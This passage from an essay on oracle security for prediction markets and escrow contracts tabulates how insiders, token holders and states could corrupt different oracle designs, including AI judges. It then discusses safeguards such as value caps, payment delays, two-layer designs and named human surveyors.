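| Insider at the source | Aggregation | A shared source, or most of the separate ones | Sources with different owners | Model: Chakka and colleagues |
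| Insider at the source | Staked voting | The public record that voters consult | Dismissal or prosecution | Argument |
| Insider at the source | Escalation | The public record that a challenger would cite | People watching a second source | Incident: the Myrnohrad map |
| Insider at the source | AI judgement | The evidence that the model reads | Evidence from someone independent | Argument |
| Token holder with a position | Single operator | A committee member or employee | Conflict-of-interest rules, lawsuits | Argument |
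| Token holder with a position | Aggregation | More reporters than the network can tolerate | Loss of stake or of a place in the network | Model: Zhai and colleagues |
| Token holder with a position | Staked voting | Other voters' expectations, or enough votes to win outright | A fall in the token's price | Incident: the Ukraine mineral market (intent disputed) |
| Token holder with a position | Escalation | The final vote or the second reviewer | Larger juries, a split of the token, slashing after review | Model: Williams and Peterson; Liu and colleagues |
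| Token holder with a position | AI judgement | Any token vote that can overrule the model | A reviewer who holds no tokens | Argument |
| State | Single operator | Staff or systems, or the company through legal orders | Courts and other authorities | Incident: Michigan's orders to Kalshi |
| State | Aggregation | Prices in a thin market, signing keys, or systems that reporters share | Deep markets, and separate keys, operators and suppliers | Incidents: Drift Protocol; Tydro's oracle provider (state suspected) |
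| State | Staked voting | Enough tokens or voters | None in the payoffs, if the loss doesn't matter | Argument |
| State | Escalation | The final reviewer or the administrators | Delay and public attention | Argument |
| State | AI judgement | The model's provider, its hardware or its sources | A model that outsiders can run again | Argument |

Half of the entries, including all four for AI judgement, are supported only by argument. This doesn't show that AI judges are safer than voters, since attackers have had little reason to target them and the models make many mistakes even without interference. Price feeds and token votes have a worse record partly because they have controlled large sums for years.

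Liu and colleagues credit Kalshi's model with preventing manipulation as well as correcting honest mistakes. This is true as long as nobody corrupts the operator, and it requires the company to attend to every market. Kalshi can deal well with traders and insiders whom it can identify, but it is weakest against a government with power over it. A pool of anonymous voters in many countries has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because a court would struggle to give them orders, but anyone with enough money can join them.

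A deep market or a large stake also does not protect against an insider at the source, who can corrupt the input to every design in the table at once. For a physical fact like the temperature of a load, a second instrument controlled by someone else would probably help more than another layer of voting.

### Limiting what a false answer can do

Some published measures reduce the damage even if the oracle gives a false answer. The simplest is to cap the value at stake. Liu and colleagues' admission test in effect caps the total value of all the agreements that voters decide at the same time. In the invented oracle, that cap is 9.75 million dollars. A cautious designer might want the test to be met even if the token's price halves and half the voters stay away. The cap would then fall to about 2.4 million dollars, or 243 shipments of chilled goods.

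If voters have too little free stake to cover every agreement, Liu and colleagues would make the extra ones wait. The delay is tolerable for a bet, but an escrow that refunds the buyer at the deadline could do so before anyone has voted. The contract should therefore pause the deadline while a dispute is waiting for voters.

A cap covers only the money the oracle's designers know about. If strangers can bet on the same answer elsewhere, an attacker's gain from a false answer can grow without limit while the escrow stays the same size. This matters for an election or a war, but probably not for one truck. A cap won't deter a state, but it does limit the loss, and a small oracle may not be able to do better.

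Delays give people time to notice a false answer. Liu and colleagues put the delay after the payment, so winners get their money quickly while the voters' stake stays locked. A longer lock leaves more time for appeals, but locked stake can't secure new agreements. Their simulation uses 48 hours as a reference, and they leave the right length to future work.

This arrangement repays victims from the liars' stake instead of recovering the original payment. If the estimate of the gain was right, the stake should be large enough to repay them in full. But if nobody appeals in time, the liars get their stake back and the victims get nothing. Once the money has moved, an adversary like the one at Binance can take it out of reach within minutes. An escrow can put the delay before the payment, so that the 10,000 dollars are still there when the buyer objects.

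**Mixed designs** force an adversary to corrupt two different things. In Chainlink 2.0, published in 2021, an alert can send a report from the ordinary network to a slower, more reliable group of adjudicators. UMA plans a similar structure for its AI bot, in which people can challenge the model's answer. The second layer helps only if it has its own evidence and keys. For the chilled goods, an inspector who measures a pallet could be that layer, because the carrier would have to both falsify the log and corrupt the inspector.

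**Named human review** leaves the final decision to people who could lose their reputations, and perhaps their licences. One of the earliest designs for decentralised prediction markets relied on trusted arbiters to report outcomes. Rahman and colleagues trace that design to a 2014 paper from Princeton, and they put Kalshi in the same category.

Parties to an escrow can copy the useful parts of Kalshi's committee by naming three licensed surveyors in the contract, requiring each to declare any interest in the result, setting a deadline for the decision, and agreeing which court can hear a complaint. A carrier who wanted a false verdict on a shipment worth 10,000 dollars would then have to corrupt two of the surveyors, and few surveyors would risk their careers for a share of that amount.

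The same panel would be a poor choice for an agreement worth $50 million, because a bribe could exceed what a surveyor earns in a lifetime. Named reviewers are also easier to threaten than anonymous ones. Bettors threatened Fabian, for example, to make him change his report about a missile. Drawing the reviewers from a longer list after the dispute begins would give an adversary less time to reach them, though a state could approach everyone on the list beforehand.
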